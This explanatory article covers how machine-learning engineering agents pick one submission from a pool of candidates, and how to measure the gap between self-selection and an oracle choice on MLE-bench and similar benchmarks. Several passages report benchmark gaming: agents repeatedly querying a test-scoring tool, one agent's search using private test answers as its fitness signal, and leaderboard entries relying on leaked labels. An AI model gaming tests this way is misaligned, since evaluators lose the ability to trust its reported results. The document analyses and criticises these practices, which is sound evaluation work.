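# Selecting the best of many AI-generated solutions without access to the test set

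## How agents build a pool of solutions and choose one

An AI agent for machine-learning engineering is a program built around a language model. It takes a dataset and a task description, writes code to train a predictive model, runs the code, looks at the result and tries again. It can produce dozens or hundreds of complete solutions in a day, but it has to submit just one, which the grader scores on data the agent has never seen. The agent therefore has to choose using a substitute for that score, usually a score it measured on its own data.

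Suppose an agent has five solutions to an image-classification task, with these accuracies in percent (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| B | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| C | 89.2 | 87.1 |
| D | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| E | 84.8 | 85.1 |

Each row is a *candidate*, one complete solution, and the five together are the *pool*. The *validation score* comes from labelled examples that the agent kept out of training, and the *test score* comes from the grader's hidden examples. An agent that sees only the validation scores will submit C. This is *self-selection*, submitting whatever looks best on the evidence the agent has. Someone who could see the test scores would submit D. This is *oracle selection*, which nobody can use in practice but which shows the best result the pool could have given.

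The *selection gap* is the oracle's test score minus the test score of the submitted candidate, here 88.3 − 87.1 = 1.2 points. A random pick would score 86.6 on average, so the *headroom*, the most any selector could gain over a random pick, is 1.7 points. Self-selection gained 0.5 of those points by choosing C. The validation scores rank the five candidates correctly except that they swap the top two, so C was chosen over the best candidate.

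### Training, validation and test data

A model can score well on the examples it learned from by memorising them, so that score is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. The standard remedy is to divide the data into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for comparing models or settings, and a test set for a final grade after all choices are made. In a competition, the organiser keeps the test labels. The agent receives the test inputs, returns its predictions, and has to make a validation set from the labelled data it was given.

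A model can't learn from the labelled examples an agent holds back for scoring. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) held back a fifth of the labelled data, which they regard as a handicap against rival agents that could train on all of it.

A small validation set has another weakness: the score depends on which few examples happened to land in it. Cross-validation spreads the luck around. In the five-fold version, the program cuts the labelled data into five equal parts, trains on four and scores on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has had its turn as the validation set. The mean of the five scores is the cross-validation score. Every labelled example contributes to it, always through a model that didn't train on that example. The cost is five training runs instead of one. (Strictly speaking, the result describes the recipe rather than any one of the five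 trained models.)

Test scores are a fair measure only if nobody uses them to make choices. If the agent in the table could see the test scores, it would submit D. If it could check them many times, it could adjust its predictions until the score went up, without the model getting any better at the task. In the experiments of *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents had a tool that scored a submission against the test labels. The analysis flagged a run as likely hill-climbing on the test score if it called the tool at least five times and at least half of the repeat calls followed only file edits, with no code re-run in between. This flagged 210 of 4,800 runs (4.4%), most of them on a task of estimating the redshift of galaxies, where the most extreme runs made up to 111 calls. Leaving those runs out barely changed the overall results.

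### How an agent makes candidates

The *harness* is the outer program that prompts the language model, runs its code and organises the search. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe AIDE, a widely copied harness, as a search through a tree of programs. Each node is a script with a score, and each branch is an attempt to improve an earlier script.

AIDE can *draft* a script from nothing by having the model write a short plan and then a single-file program. It can *debug* a script that crashed, using the error log. Or it can *improve* a working script by making exactly one change, such as a different optimiser, so that the cause of any change in the score is clear. AIDE chooses among these operations by a fixed rule. It drafts until it has a set number of first attempts, then debugs a broken script if one is still within its repair limit, and otherwise improves the best working script.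 *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) added *crossover*, which combines useful parts of two candidates into a new one.

In AIDE, the model writes a candidate solution as text and the harness runs it. Newer harnesses often give the work to a coding agent that can open files, run commands and fix its own errors before returning a solution. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) found that this change in working environment made a bigger difference than anything else they varied.

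Agents also differ in which earlier candidate, if any, the next one builds on. With independent attempts, known as *best-of-N*, every candidate starts from scratch, and the harness keeps the one that a selector ranks first. A chain always continues from the latest candidate, regardless of its quality. A greedy search continues from the candidate with the highest validation score so far, as AIDE does once its drafts are done.

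Greedy search can get stuck polishing a mediocre idea, and tree search with an exploration bonus is meant to prevent that. In the version of Toledo and colleagues, the harness walks down the tree from the root, and at each step it moves from a node $u$ to the child $v$ with the largest value of

$$Q(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)+\varepsilon}}$$

Here $Q(v)$ is the running average of the validation scores found at $v$ and below it, $N$ is the number of visits to a node, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely visited, so the search eventually returns to them even if their scores are middling. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the search favours these branches.

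Evolutionary search keeps a fixed-size population of solutions. It picks parents at random, favoring those with higher validation scores, creates offspring by improvement or crossover, and replaces the weakest members with the offspring. Hambardzumyan and colleagues base the odds of selection on a candidate's rank in the population instead of its raw score, because score scales vary widely between tasks.

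The choice among these search strategies may not matter much for a strong agent. Brilliantov and colleagues ran best-of-N, a chain, greedy search and a bandit-style tree search with the same model and the same 24-hour budget, and found no significant difference between any two. The largest gap was between tree search and best-of-N, with tree search 2.7 percentile points ahead (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +6.6). One uninterrupted session, in which the agent decided what to try next, won significantly more medals than any of the four.

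Best-of-N search uses the validation score only at the end, to choose a solution. Greedy, tree and evolutionary search also use it to decide which candidates to develop further, so a candidate whose score overstates its quality can fill the pool with its variants. Although best-of-N avoids this problem, Brilliantov and colleagues found that it had a larger selection gap than the single session, at 6.8 percentile points against 1.9. They suggest that the single session benefits from reusing the same validation code throughout.

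### The usual final rule

When time runs out, most of these systems submit the candidate with the highest validation score (or the lowest, if the metric is an error). AIDE's published algorithm ends with exactly this step:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s \in \{s_0,\dots,s_N\}} h(s)$$

where $s_0,\dots,s_N$ are the candidates, starting from an empty root, and $h$ is the evaluator's score. In the set-up of Toledo and colleagues, $h$ is the mean five-fold cross-validation score, and their tree-search and evolutionary agents finish with the same rule as AIDE. It is still in use. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, put most of their effort into diagnosing what makes a task hard before any search begins, yet their final tuning stage also keeps the version with the highest validation performance.

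The formula uses the same $h$ for all candidates, but agents often don't enforce this. In the agents of Toledo and colleagues, each candidate's own program computes its validation score, and a language model then reads the score from the program's printed output. C's 89.2 and D's 88.5 could therefore come from different examples, or either program could have calculated its score incorrectly.

### MLE-bench, medals and percentile ranks

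Much of the evidence on these agents comes from MLE-bench, a benchmark that Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) assembled at OpenAI from machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. They started from 5,673 completed competitions, screened 586 by hand and kept 75. They rated 15 of these as high in complexity, 38 as medium and 22 as low, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time.

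Kaggle often keeps its test labels private even after a competition has closed, so Chan and colleagues built new test sets for those competitions in MLE-bench, normally from a tenth of the public training data. An agent gets 24 hours per competition and a tool that checks whether a submission file is valid but doesn't score it. Human competitors often had more feedback, because many Kaggle competitions allow up to five scored submissions a day to a public leaderboard. Some people overfitted to that leaderboard, which is why MLE-bench ranks agents against the private one.

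The headline metric is the *medal rate*, the share of runs whose submission would have earned at least a bronze medal. With 1,000 teams or more, bronze goes to the top 10%. With 250 to 999 teams it goes to the top 100, and in smaller competitions to the top 40%. The main alternative is the *percentile rank*, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues compute as

$$P = \frac{N-R}{N-1}\times 100$$

for rank $R$ among $N$ entries. They prefer it because it registers progress anywhere on the leaderboard, whereas the medal rate registers only the crossing of a line.

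Medals and percentile rank can disagree badly. *MLE-World* (2026) gives the example of a competition to spot cacti in aerial photographs, where 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. A submission scoring 0.99996 lands at the 87.7th percentile and wins no medal. In the same experiments, AIDE had twice the gold-medal rate of a search policy named Fusion, but Fusion's mean percentile was 10.4 points higher, partly because it produced valid submissions more often. Percentile rank can also mislead on crowded leaderboards, where a trivial difference in score can move a submission hundreds of places.

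In 2024 the best system Chan and colleagues tested, AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview model, won medals in 16.9% of attempts. The figure rose to 34.1% when any medal in eight runs per competition counted as a success, but that assumes a perfect selector. In November 2026 Chen and colleagues reported 70.7% for Pro² Agent in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48 hours, from one run per time budget. Better models account for part of the rise. In *MARS*, Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) reran AIDE with Gemini 3 Pro and it reached 32.4%, although they also used a more powerful graphics processor than the 2024 experiments.

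Running all 75 competitions is expensive, so many papers use a subset. MLE-bench Lite consists of the 22 low-complexity tasks. OpenAI chose a second subset, now usually called MLE-bench-30, by taking 30 varied competitions from those under 50 gigabytes and under ten hours. Five are low in complexity, 20 are medium and five are high. Scores from different subsets are not comparable. For example, the leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository gives the agent MLEvolve a medal rate of 80% on the low-complexity tasks and 42% on the high-complexity ones.

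That leaderboard also shows how hard it is to keep a test set hidden. The repository lists several competitions whose files give away test labels. In one, about requests for free pizza, a field naming the giver reveals whether the request succeeded. The top entry, with a medal rate of 77.8% in February 2026, has a mark that OpenAI adds when developers report that their agent used leaked labels. In their comparison for Pro² Agent, Chen and colleagues exclude submissions that used test-set feedback.

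### The generalization gap and the selection gap

Candidate C scored 89.2 on validation and 87.1 on test. The 2.1-point difference is C's *generalization gap*, which would exist even if C were the only candidate in the pool. The selection gap is the difference in test score between the oracle's pick and the submitted candidate.

Papers often conflate the generalization gap with the loss from selecting on validation scores. Toledo and colleagues define the gap as the difference between validation and test scores, but under the same heading they measure how many medals an agent loses by choosing its final solution by validation score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues do the same. Brilliantov and colleagues use two terms for what is apparently the same quantity, "selection gap" for best-of-N and "validation gap" for the single session.

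The difference is not pedantic. Imagine that the hidden images came from a worse camera and every test score in the table fell by five points. C's generalization gap would jump to 7.1, while the selection gap would stay at exactly 1.2, because D would still beat C by the same margin. Write $v$ for a validation score, $t$ for a test score and $g = v - t$ for the generalization gap. Then

$$t_D - t_C = (g_C - g_D) - (v_C - v_D)$$

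which for the table is (2.1 − 0.2) − (89.2 − 88.5) = 1.2. Self-selection picked C because $v_C$ was at least as large as $v_D$, so the last bracket can't be negative, and the selection gap can never exceed the difference between the two generalization gaps. Any optimism that all candidates share cancels out. What costs the agent points is optimism that some candidates have and others lack.

All of this applies to raw scores. When results are counted in medals, the 1.2-point loss matters only if the bronze threshold falls between the scores of C and D, in which case the agent misses the medal.

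## Measuring how far a choice falls short of the best in the pool

An evaluator who holds the test labels can measure how much a final choice cost. The agent first finishes its run and names its submission. The evaluator then scores every candidate in the pool on the test set, including the ones the agent rejected, and reports the average test score of the pool ($\bar t$, what a random pick earns on average), the test score of the submitted candidate ($t_{\text{self}}$) and the highest test score in the pool ($t_{\text{oracle}}$). The selection gap is $t_{\text{oracle}} - t_{\text{self}}$, and the share of headroom recovered is

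$$\frac{t_{\text{self}}-\bar t}{t_{\text{oracle}}-\bar t}$$

For the five image classifiers in the earlier table this is 0.5 / 1.7, or 29%.

The share is negative if the selector does worse than chance, and it is unstable when the candidates are nearly equal, because the headroom is close to zero. Across many tasks, it is safer to average the gains and the headrooms separately, then divide the average gain by the average headroom. The evaluator also needs a rule for candidates that crashed or produced an invalid file. Leaving them out raises the average score of a random pick. Counting them as failures is stricter, and several entries on the leaderboard kept by Chan and colleagues similarly fill in the missing parts of incomplete runs with failing scores.

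### The expected best of k candidates

The oracle's score can only go up as the pool grows, so an agent with 100 candidates will tend to have a higher ceiling than one with ten, even if the candidates are no better on average. To compare them fairly, the evaluator can estimate the best score to expect from $k$ candidates, using all $M$ that are available. Sort the scores from worst to best, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(M)}$, and compute

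$$\sum_{i=k}^{M} x_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{M}{k}}$$

There are $\binom{M}{k}$ ways to draw $k$ candidates from $M$. Candidate $i$ is the best of a draw exactly when the other $k-1$ come from the $i-1$ candidates below it, which can happen in $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ ways. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) derives the formula by this counting argument. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) also proves it unbiased for independent candidates and gives a form of the weight that avoids enormous binomial coefficients:

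$$\frac{k}{M-k+1}\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\frac{i-j}{M-j+1}$$

The five test scores, in order, are 85.1, 85.8, 86.7, 87.1 and 88.3. For $k=3$, ten draws are possible. The highest score is 86.7 in one draw, 87.1 in three and 88.3 in six, so the expected best of three is (86.7 + 3 × 87.1 + 6 × 88.3) / 10 = 87.78.

The same weights give the expected result of self-selection. Sort the candidates by validation score instead, and put their test scores into the sum:

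| k | Oracle | Highest validation score | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.60 | 86.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 87.37 | 87.25 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 87.78 | 87.42 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 88.06 | 87.34 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 88.30 | 87.10 | 1.20 |

The scores in the oracle's column keep rising as candidates are added, while self-selection peaks at three candidates and then gets worse. Larger draws are more likely to contain C, and self-selection picks C over the better candidate D whenever both are present. An evaluator who looked only at the oracle's column would conclude that more candidates always help.

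The formula assumes the candidates are independent draws from the same process, as in best-of-N. In a tree search, later candidates build on earlier ones, so you can't estimate what a shorter search would have found from a random subset of the tree. Candidates also take different amounts of time to produce. Brilliantov and colleagues accounted for this in best-of-N by simulating 24-hour runs from finished independent attempts. They added attempts to each run until the next one would have exceeded the time budget, then averaged the results over many runs.

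Unbiased estimates can still be inaccurate. When $k$ is close to $M$, nearly all the weight falls on the top few scores (with $k=4$ in the example, candidate D alone gets 80%), so a different pool could give a quite different estimate. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) therefore compares such estimators by variance and mean squared error as well as by bias.

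### Pass@k, the pass-or-fail version

Sometimes a candidate simply passes or fails, for example by winning a medal or not. If $c$ of $n$ attempts succeeded, the chance that $k$ of them drawn at random include at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that all $k$ sampled runs are failures. With ten runs, two medals and $k=3$, this probability is 56/120, so pass@3 is 53%, compared with 20% for a single run. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the two estimators and notes that they are identical when the score is binary.

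At least one of three such attempts would win a medal 53% of the time, but the agent can submit only one. If it picks at random, its medal rate stays at 20%. It would reach 53% only by recognising a medal-winning candidate every time there was one, so 53% is the upper limit for any method of picking among the three. The 34.1% medal rate of o1-preview over eight runs is also an upper limit of this kind.

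Pass@k is a real result on tasks where anyone can recognise a success. If a proof checker accepts one of 50 attempted proofs, the user keeps that one and ignores the rest. A validation score of 89.2 doesn't give the same confirmation that a trained model has succeeded.

### Luck in the oracle's score

Test sets are finite, so part of the highest test score is usually due to luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves more generally that if several independent measurements have the same distribution and vary at all, the expected value of the highest is greater than that of any one of them.

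Suppose five models would each get 87% of images right in the long run, and the evaluator tests each on its own 1,000 images. A measured score then has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the highest of the five will average about 88.2%. The evaluator would find 1.2 points of headroom, and an average selection gap of 1.2 points for any selector at all, in a pool of equally good models. That is as large as the gap in the table. (In practice the candidates share one test set and so share some of their luck, which makes the effect smaller.)

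The submitted candidate's score doesn't have this bias, as long as the agent never saw the test labels. The measured selection gap therefore tends to overstate how much better the best candidate really is. Brilliantov and colleagues attribute part of best-of-N's selection gap to noise and consider that part unavoidable.

If there is enough test data, the evaluator can use one half to make the oracle's choice and the other half to score it. The resulting score is fair for the chosen candidate and, if anything, underestimates the best one in the pool. The ordinary oracle score is still an upper bound on what a selector could have scored on that particular test set.

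### One choice for all examples, or one for each

The oracle described so far picks one candidate for the whole test set. A *per-example oracle* picks a candidate separately for each test example, so it gets an example right if any candidate did. If two classifiers are each right on 80 of 100 images and never get the same image wrong, the first oracle scores 80% and the per-example oracle scores 100%.

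Some of that extra headroom can be illusory. If five models answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the per-example oracle scores about 97%, because all five rarely miss the same question, but no real selector could expect to score more than 50%.

The appropriate oracle is the one with the same freedom as the selector. On MLE-bench an agent hands in one set of predictions per competition, so the oracle should choose one candidate per competition. A per-example oracle suits a system that sends each input to whichever of several models seems best for it. (An agent that averages the predictions of several candidates has made a new candidate, which may beat both the old ones and the oracle that was limited to them.)

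### Headroom that no selector recovered

*When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba et al., 2026) studies a per-example selection system. The task was to predict, from 14 days of a student's activity on the online course platform edX, whether the student would be inactive for the next 14 days. For each student, a selector had to choose which of five trained classifiers to trust.

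In the main experiment, with 800 training examples and 200 test examples, the best single classifier was right 76.2% of the time and the per-example oracle 82.5%. That left 6.3 points of headroom, measured from the best single classifier rather than the pool average. The researchers tried a nearest-neighbour lookup, a neural network trained to imitate the oracle's choices, and several reinforcement-learning methods. All of them scored between 74.3% and 75.3%, which was worse than using the best single classifier for every example.

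Crosse and colleagues think the selectors' inputs didn't contain enough information about which classifier would be right. When they compared each student with the ten most similar ones, the oracle's preferred classifier was the same only 39% of the time. Two reinforcement-learning methods agreed with the oracle on 36% and 51% of students, but their accuracies were within about a percentage point of each other. Some of the differences in the oracle's choices for similar students are probably meaningless, because at least two classifiers were right in 78% of cases and the oracle's choice among them didn't affect accuracy.

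The result held across 16 combinations of observation and prediction periods. The headroom averaged 9.7 points, and the imitation network averaged 1.6 points below the best single classifier.

That comparison somewhat understates the selectors' performance, because the "best single classifier" was chosen by its test score, which a practitioner would not have. In a larger experiment with 8,000 training and 2,000 test examples, the classifier with the highest training accuracy scored 74.4% on the test. The imitation network scored 75.3%, the same as the classifier chosen in hindsight. The network was therefore slightly better than a choice a practitioner could have made, but it recovered none of the headroom. All the data come from one introductory course at one institution, and other pools may be easier to choose from.

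In *Amplitude-Only FFN Intervention for Tool-Structured LLM Inference*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found no significant benefit from a learned selector, which ranked ways of masking a language model's internal activations. The selector had to pick one of these masks, even when leaving the model unchanged would have been better.

### When an oracle's score becomes the result

Publishing an oracle's score is fine as long as readers know what it is. Brilliantov and colleagues also tested agents on NatureBench, where the agent tries to beat the published result of a recent paper from a Nature-family journal and can check its test score any number of times. They state that their NatureBench figures use the best score reached at any point in a run. *Praxist* (2026) similarly reports the highest-scoring official attempt that passed an integrity check for each MLE-bench competition. Its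 developers rejected 90,423 attempts as contaminated and chose not to compare their results with the public leaderboard. Taking the highest official score is still oracle selection, so the results don't show what the agent would have submitted on its own.

A dispute on the MLE-bench leaderboard concerned a stronger use of the test answers. In *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, hundredwz (2026) submitted three runs of LoongFlow, an agent based on evolutionary search. Another user, AtrixTang, objected that LoongFlow's code graded each new candidate against the private test answers and used the score as the fitness signal, the number that guides the search. According to AtrixTang, the LoongFlow team had already acknowledged this in an earlier discussion.

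If the test score guides the search, the selection gap is zero because the agent and the oracle use the same scores. The final score also isn't a valid upper bound for a run without test access, since the candidates have adapted to the test set.

AtrixTang wanted OpenAI to move such entries to a separate "Oracle / Skyline" track. A third user, JunnHuo, pointed out that nobody could check for the same practice in agents whose code was private. The maintainer, joe-needham, replied that OpenAI doesn't require source code, but the leaderboard shows whether it is available. He accepted the entry on 20 February 2026 without answering the objection about test scores. The leaderboard listed LoongFlow at 62.7% and marked it as having known leakage.

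The objectors seem to have got some of what they wanted. In May, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026) described the top-scoring agent, Disarray, as disqualified for test-set feedback and listed in an additional table. OpenAI had already paused new submissions, with a note dated 24 April. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) connects the pause to another fairness problem, which is that some agents search the web while they work and could find the winning solutions to the competition they are attempting.

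### What a trustworthy report contains

A report should give the self-selected score and the oracle score together, because either can hide what the other shows. Brilliantov and colleagues compared several ways of organising agents on 14 of the harder MLE-bench tasks, with 24 hours for each run. These are the mean percentile ranks, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Set-up | Self-selected | Oracle | Selection gap |
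|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 66.5 [62.5, 70.0] | 69.3 [65.8, 72.1] | 2.8 |
| One session, encouraged to delegate to subagents | 63.6 [59.3, 68.3] | 67.4 [63.2, 72.0] | 3.8 |
| Three parallel sessions | 67.8 [64.6, 70.6] | 71.8 [69.3, 73.8] | 4.0 |
| Three parallel sessions that exchange messages | 58.9 [53.5, 64.1] | 68.6 [65.8, 71.1] | 9.7 |

By oracle score, three sessions that exchange messages do about as well as one session working alone, but their actual submissions were 7.6 percentile points worse. Most of the loss came from choosing badly among the candidates, though someone who saw only the self-selected scores might blame the candidates' quality.

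The reader also needs to know the size of the pool, since the oracle's score depends on it, and the rule used to pick the submission. The budget should include hardware as well as hours. Chan and colleagues ask for both to be reported if they differ from the benchmark's defaults of 24 hours, 36 virtual processor cores, 440 GB of memory and one A10 graphics card.

They also ask for at least three runs with different random seeds, reported as a mean with its standard error. Three runs is a small sample, so a standard error of 0.00, which appears several times on the leaderboard, may only mean that every run won the same number of medals. On the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite, one medal changes the score by 4.5 percentage points. *Why Solve It Twice* (2026) reports that its agent HASTE won medals in 17 of the 22 tasks (77.3%), but warns that differences under 5 points are within the noise and that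 its own figure comes from one long campaign rather than repeated runs.

Brilliantov and colleagues compute intervals by keeping the set of tasks fixed and resampling the runs within each task. The intervals therefore show how much the average might change if they ran the same tasks again, but don't account for how the result might differ on another set of competitions. To compare two agents, they take the difference on each task and then average those differences, so that variation in difficulty between tasks doesn't hide the difference between the agents.

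A report should also say whether test scores reached the agent, the search or the person choosing the submission. Warlockee does this well in the entry for the agent Orze, stating that the agent saw no signal from the test set and that internal cross-validation alone decided the submissions. Warlockee also discloses that the headline 90.9% on MLE-bench Lite comes from a single seed. But the entry's list of 22 competitions leaves out the one on New York taxi fares, where Orze got no medal (warlockee blames a fault in the grader). It also includes Spaceship Titanic, where Orze got a gold medal but which isn't on the official list. On the official 22, Orze would have 19 medals (86.4%) instead of 20.

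## How large the shortfall is in machine-learning agents

Agents that submit the candidate with the highest validation score have had medal rates between zero and about 16 percentage points lower than an oracle choosing from the same candidates. Most of the evidence comes from Toledo et al. (2025) and Brilliantov et al. (2026), who used tasks from MLE-bench and recorded test scores that the agents normally couldn't see.

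### Losses during the search and losses at the end

Misleading validation scores may lead an agent to develop the wrong candidates, so that its pool never contains a very good one. An agent can also lose points by submitting the wrong candidate from a pool that does contain a very good one.

Toledo and colleagues separated these losses by giving agents the test scores on purpose. They compared three set-ups:

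- Validation scores guide the search and decide the submission, as in normal use.
- Validation scores guide the search, but test scores decide the submission.
- Test scores guide the search and decide the submission.

The agents worked on the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite for 24 hours each, using the language model DeepSeek R1, with 20 runs per task. One agent was AIDE, which searches greedily. The other three used improved prompts and searched by greedy, tree or evolutionary methods. This is how much their medal rates rose, in percentage points, when test scores replaced validation scores throughout:

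| Agent | Gain from test scores throughout | Share of that gain from an oracle final choice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 9.4 | all |
| Evolutionary search | 12.4 | all |
| Greedy search, improved prompts | 15.0 | over 60% |
| AIDE | 16.6 | over 60% |

An oracle that made only the final choice added 9 to 13 points, depending on the agent. For tree and evolutionary search, that was as good as having test scores from the start. Their pools already contained the medal-winning candidates, but the agents failed to pick them.

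Up to 40% of the greedy agents' shortfall, or about six points, arose during the search, since it remained even when an oracle picked the final solution. This makes sense because greedy search always builds on the solution with the best validation score so far, and one inflated score can misdirect many hours of work.

The six points may overstate the damage to the search, though. An agent that searches with test scores can adapt its candidates to the examples in the test set, and greedy search optimizes most aggressively for whatever score it is given. Some of the extra gain could therefore come from fitting the test set rather than from finding better models.

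Even so, a perfect final choice would have raised the medal rate more than improved prompts and tree search did together in the same experiments. Improved prompts raised the greedy agent's medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%, and switching to tree search raised it to about 47%.

### Three submissions instead of one

The right candidate was usually near the top of the validation ranking. Toledo and colleagues took the $k$ candidates with the highest validation scores in each pool and counted the best test score among them. With $k=3$, the agents' medal rate was about 10 points higher than when they submitted only the top candidate, which is most of what they could gain by choosing the candidate with the best test score from the entire pool.

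As a control, they drew $k$ candidates at random and again took the best test score among them. The top $k$ by validation score did better, so validation scores do help identify good candidates, but they don't rank the top few correctly.

The advantage of top-$k$ over random-$k$ was larger for tree and evolutionary search than for the greedy agents. Toledo and colleagues suggest that tree and evolutionary search produced more varied pools. If a pool consists mostly of small edits to one program, three random members will do nearly as well as the three with the highest scores.

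An agent that may submit only once can't gain these 10 points, because the top-$k$ score uses the test set to choose among the three. Given this result, though, a better selector would only need to compare a few top candidates more carefully, rather than re-examine a hundred.

### Equal ceilings and unequal submissions

Brilliantov and colleagues measured the selection gap for five ways of using 24 hours on one graphics processor. They used the language model GLM 5.2 and 29 tasks, 24 of which are outside the easy Lite set. These are mean percentile ranks, with 95% intervals for the gap:

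| Strategy | Self-selected | Oracle | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single long session | 69.30 | 71.18 | 1.88 [0.81, 3.21] |
| Best-of-N | 64.21 | 71.04 | 6.83 [4.34, 9.63] |
| UCB1 (tree search) | 66.92 | 70.89 | 3.97 [2.48, 5.37] |
| Greedy | 66.19 | 68.98 | 2.79 [1.01, 5.05] |
| Chain | 64.72 | 66.87 | 2.15 [1.41, 2.90] |

The oracle scores of the single session, best-of-N and UCB1, meaning the scores of the best candidate in each pool, are within 0.3 points of each other, but the scores of their submissions differ by up to 5.1 points. Best-of-N trails the single session by 5.1 points, of which 5.0 come from its larger selection gap and 0.1 from its lower oracle score. UCB1 trails by 2.4 points, of which 2.1 come from its larger selection gap.

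The chain trails the single session by 4.6 points, and 4.3 of those come from a lower ceiling. It picks well, but from weaker candidates. Best-of-N submits work of almost the same quality because it finds better candidates but often fails to pick them. Improving best-of-N would therefore require better selection, while improving the chain would require better search.

When Brilliantov and colleagues compared the strategies task by task, the single session's lead in percentile rank was statistically significant over best-of-N (1.3 to 9.0 points) and over the chain (1.0 to 8.4), but its leads over UCB1 and greedy search could be due to chance.

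### How much of the headroom the agents recover

A gap of 6.8 points sounds bad for best-of-N, but picking at random would have been much worse. In the same set-up, a single attempt with GLM 5.2 reached the 55.2nd percentile on average. The headroom was therefore about 15.9 points, and choosing by validation score gained 9.1 of them, or 57%. (This is approximate, because the method of packing attempts into 24-hour runs discards some of the longer ones.)

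*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar share with newer models and quite different tasks. It gave agents 26 engineering tasks, six of them in machine learning. The tasks included speeding up a database, designing an electric aircraft and training a small language model to solve chess puzzles. The agents could test their work on the cases provided, but the final score came from hidden ones. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best achievable result.

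Each model made eight independent attempts at each task. The strongest, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 54.6 on average, and an oracle choosing the model's best attempt at each task would have scored 68.3. For the seven strongest models, the oracle added 13.7 to 18.3 points. According to Cole and colleagues, an agent that chose attempts by its own development scores would keep about half of that gain.

It would do so even though models scored, on average, 18 points higher on the provided development cases than on the hidden ones. An overestimate shared by all eight attempts doesn't affect which one is chosen.

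More attempts raise the score of the best available solution faster than the score of the submitted one. In the best-of-N runs of Brilliantov and colleagues, going from 12 to 24 hours raised the oracle's score by 3.1 points, from 68.0 to 71.0, and the submission's score by 1.7, from 62.6 to 64.2 (gains computed before rounding). The agent again kept about half of the improvement. However, the growth in the selection gap may be partly noise, because the intervals for the 12-hour and 24-hour gaps overlap heavily.

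### Parallel sessions

Running several long sessions at once has the same effect. In a 24-hour comparison by Brilliantov and colleagues on 14 tasks, three parallel sessions raised the ceiling by 2.5 percentile points over one session, but the submissions improved by only 1.3 points, which is well within the noise.

The effect was more dramatic in 12-hour runs on the same 14 tasks:

| Set-up, 12 hours | Self-selected | Oracle | Selection gap |
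|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 58.8 | 63.2 | 4.3 |
| Three parallel sessions | 59.8 | 70.4 | 10.6 |
| Three parallel sessions that exchange messages | 56.3 | 63.4 | 7.1 |

Running three independent sessions raised the oracle's score by 7.2 points but the score of the actual submissions by only 0.9. The oracle's medal rate rose from 45.2% to 57.1%, while the actual rate rose from 40.3% to 43.2%. Together, the sessions found much better solutions in half a day than one session could, but most of the gain was lost because the selection rule often failed to pick those solutions.

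When the sessions could exchange messages, the ceiling fell back to that of one session. Perhaps the messages led them to similar approaches, although Brilliantov and colleagues didn't test this. The 12-hour agents also received reminders of how much time had passed, while the 24-hour agents didn't, so the difference between the two experiments isn't due to time alone.

### The gap in published harnesses

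Brilliantov and colleagues then ran four published harnesses and their own single session under the same conditions, on 30 tasks with 24 hours each. The harnesses build and choose candidates in different ways:

- MLEvolve searches a tree of complete scripts. It submits the one with the best self-reported validation score, which a language model extracts from the program's printed output.
- AiScientist is one continuing conversation in which the agent must compare its own candidates before submitting.
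- Arbor keeps a tree of ideas and sends agents to test them.
- ScienceFlow uses one or more exploratory workers.

These are the selection gaps, with percentile points before the slash and points of medal rate after it. A dash means the combination wasn't part of the comparison.

| Harness | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single session | 2.8 / 5.6 | 1.8 / 2.5 | 4.7 / 4.5 | 3.4 / 4.4 |
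| AiScientist | 1.3 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 2.8 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 3.3 |
| Arbor | 1.1 / 1.1 | 1.4 / 1.7 | 2.8 / 1.1 | – |
| MLEvolve | 6.4 / 13.3 | 10.6 / 10.8 | 12.3 / 13.3 | 7.9 / 8.9 |
| ScienceFlow | – | 11.2 / 15.6 | 4.8 / 5.6 | – |

MLEvolve loses 9 to 13 points of medal rate with every model. Toledo and colleagues found the same range in 2025 for similar agents, on easier tasks and with an older model. The single session, AiScientist and Arbor lose less than six points with the same models. Better language models alone therefore don't seem to have closed the gap, and how a harness produces and compares its candidates matters a good deal.

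ScienceFlow's gap was more than twice as large with two parallel workers as with one. This fits the results for parallel sessions, but the model also differed (GLM 5.2 with two workers, DeepSeek V4 Flash with one), so the results are harder to interpret.

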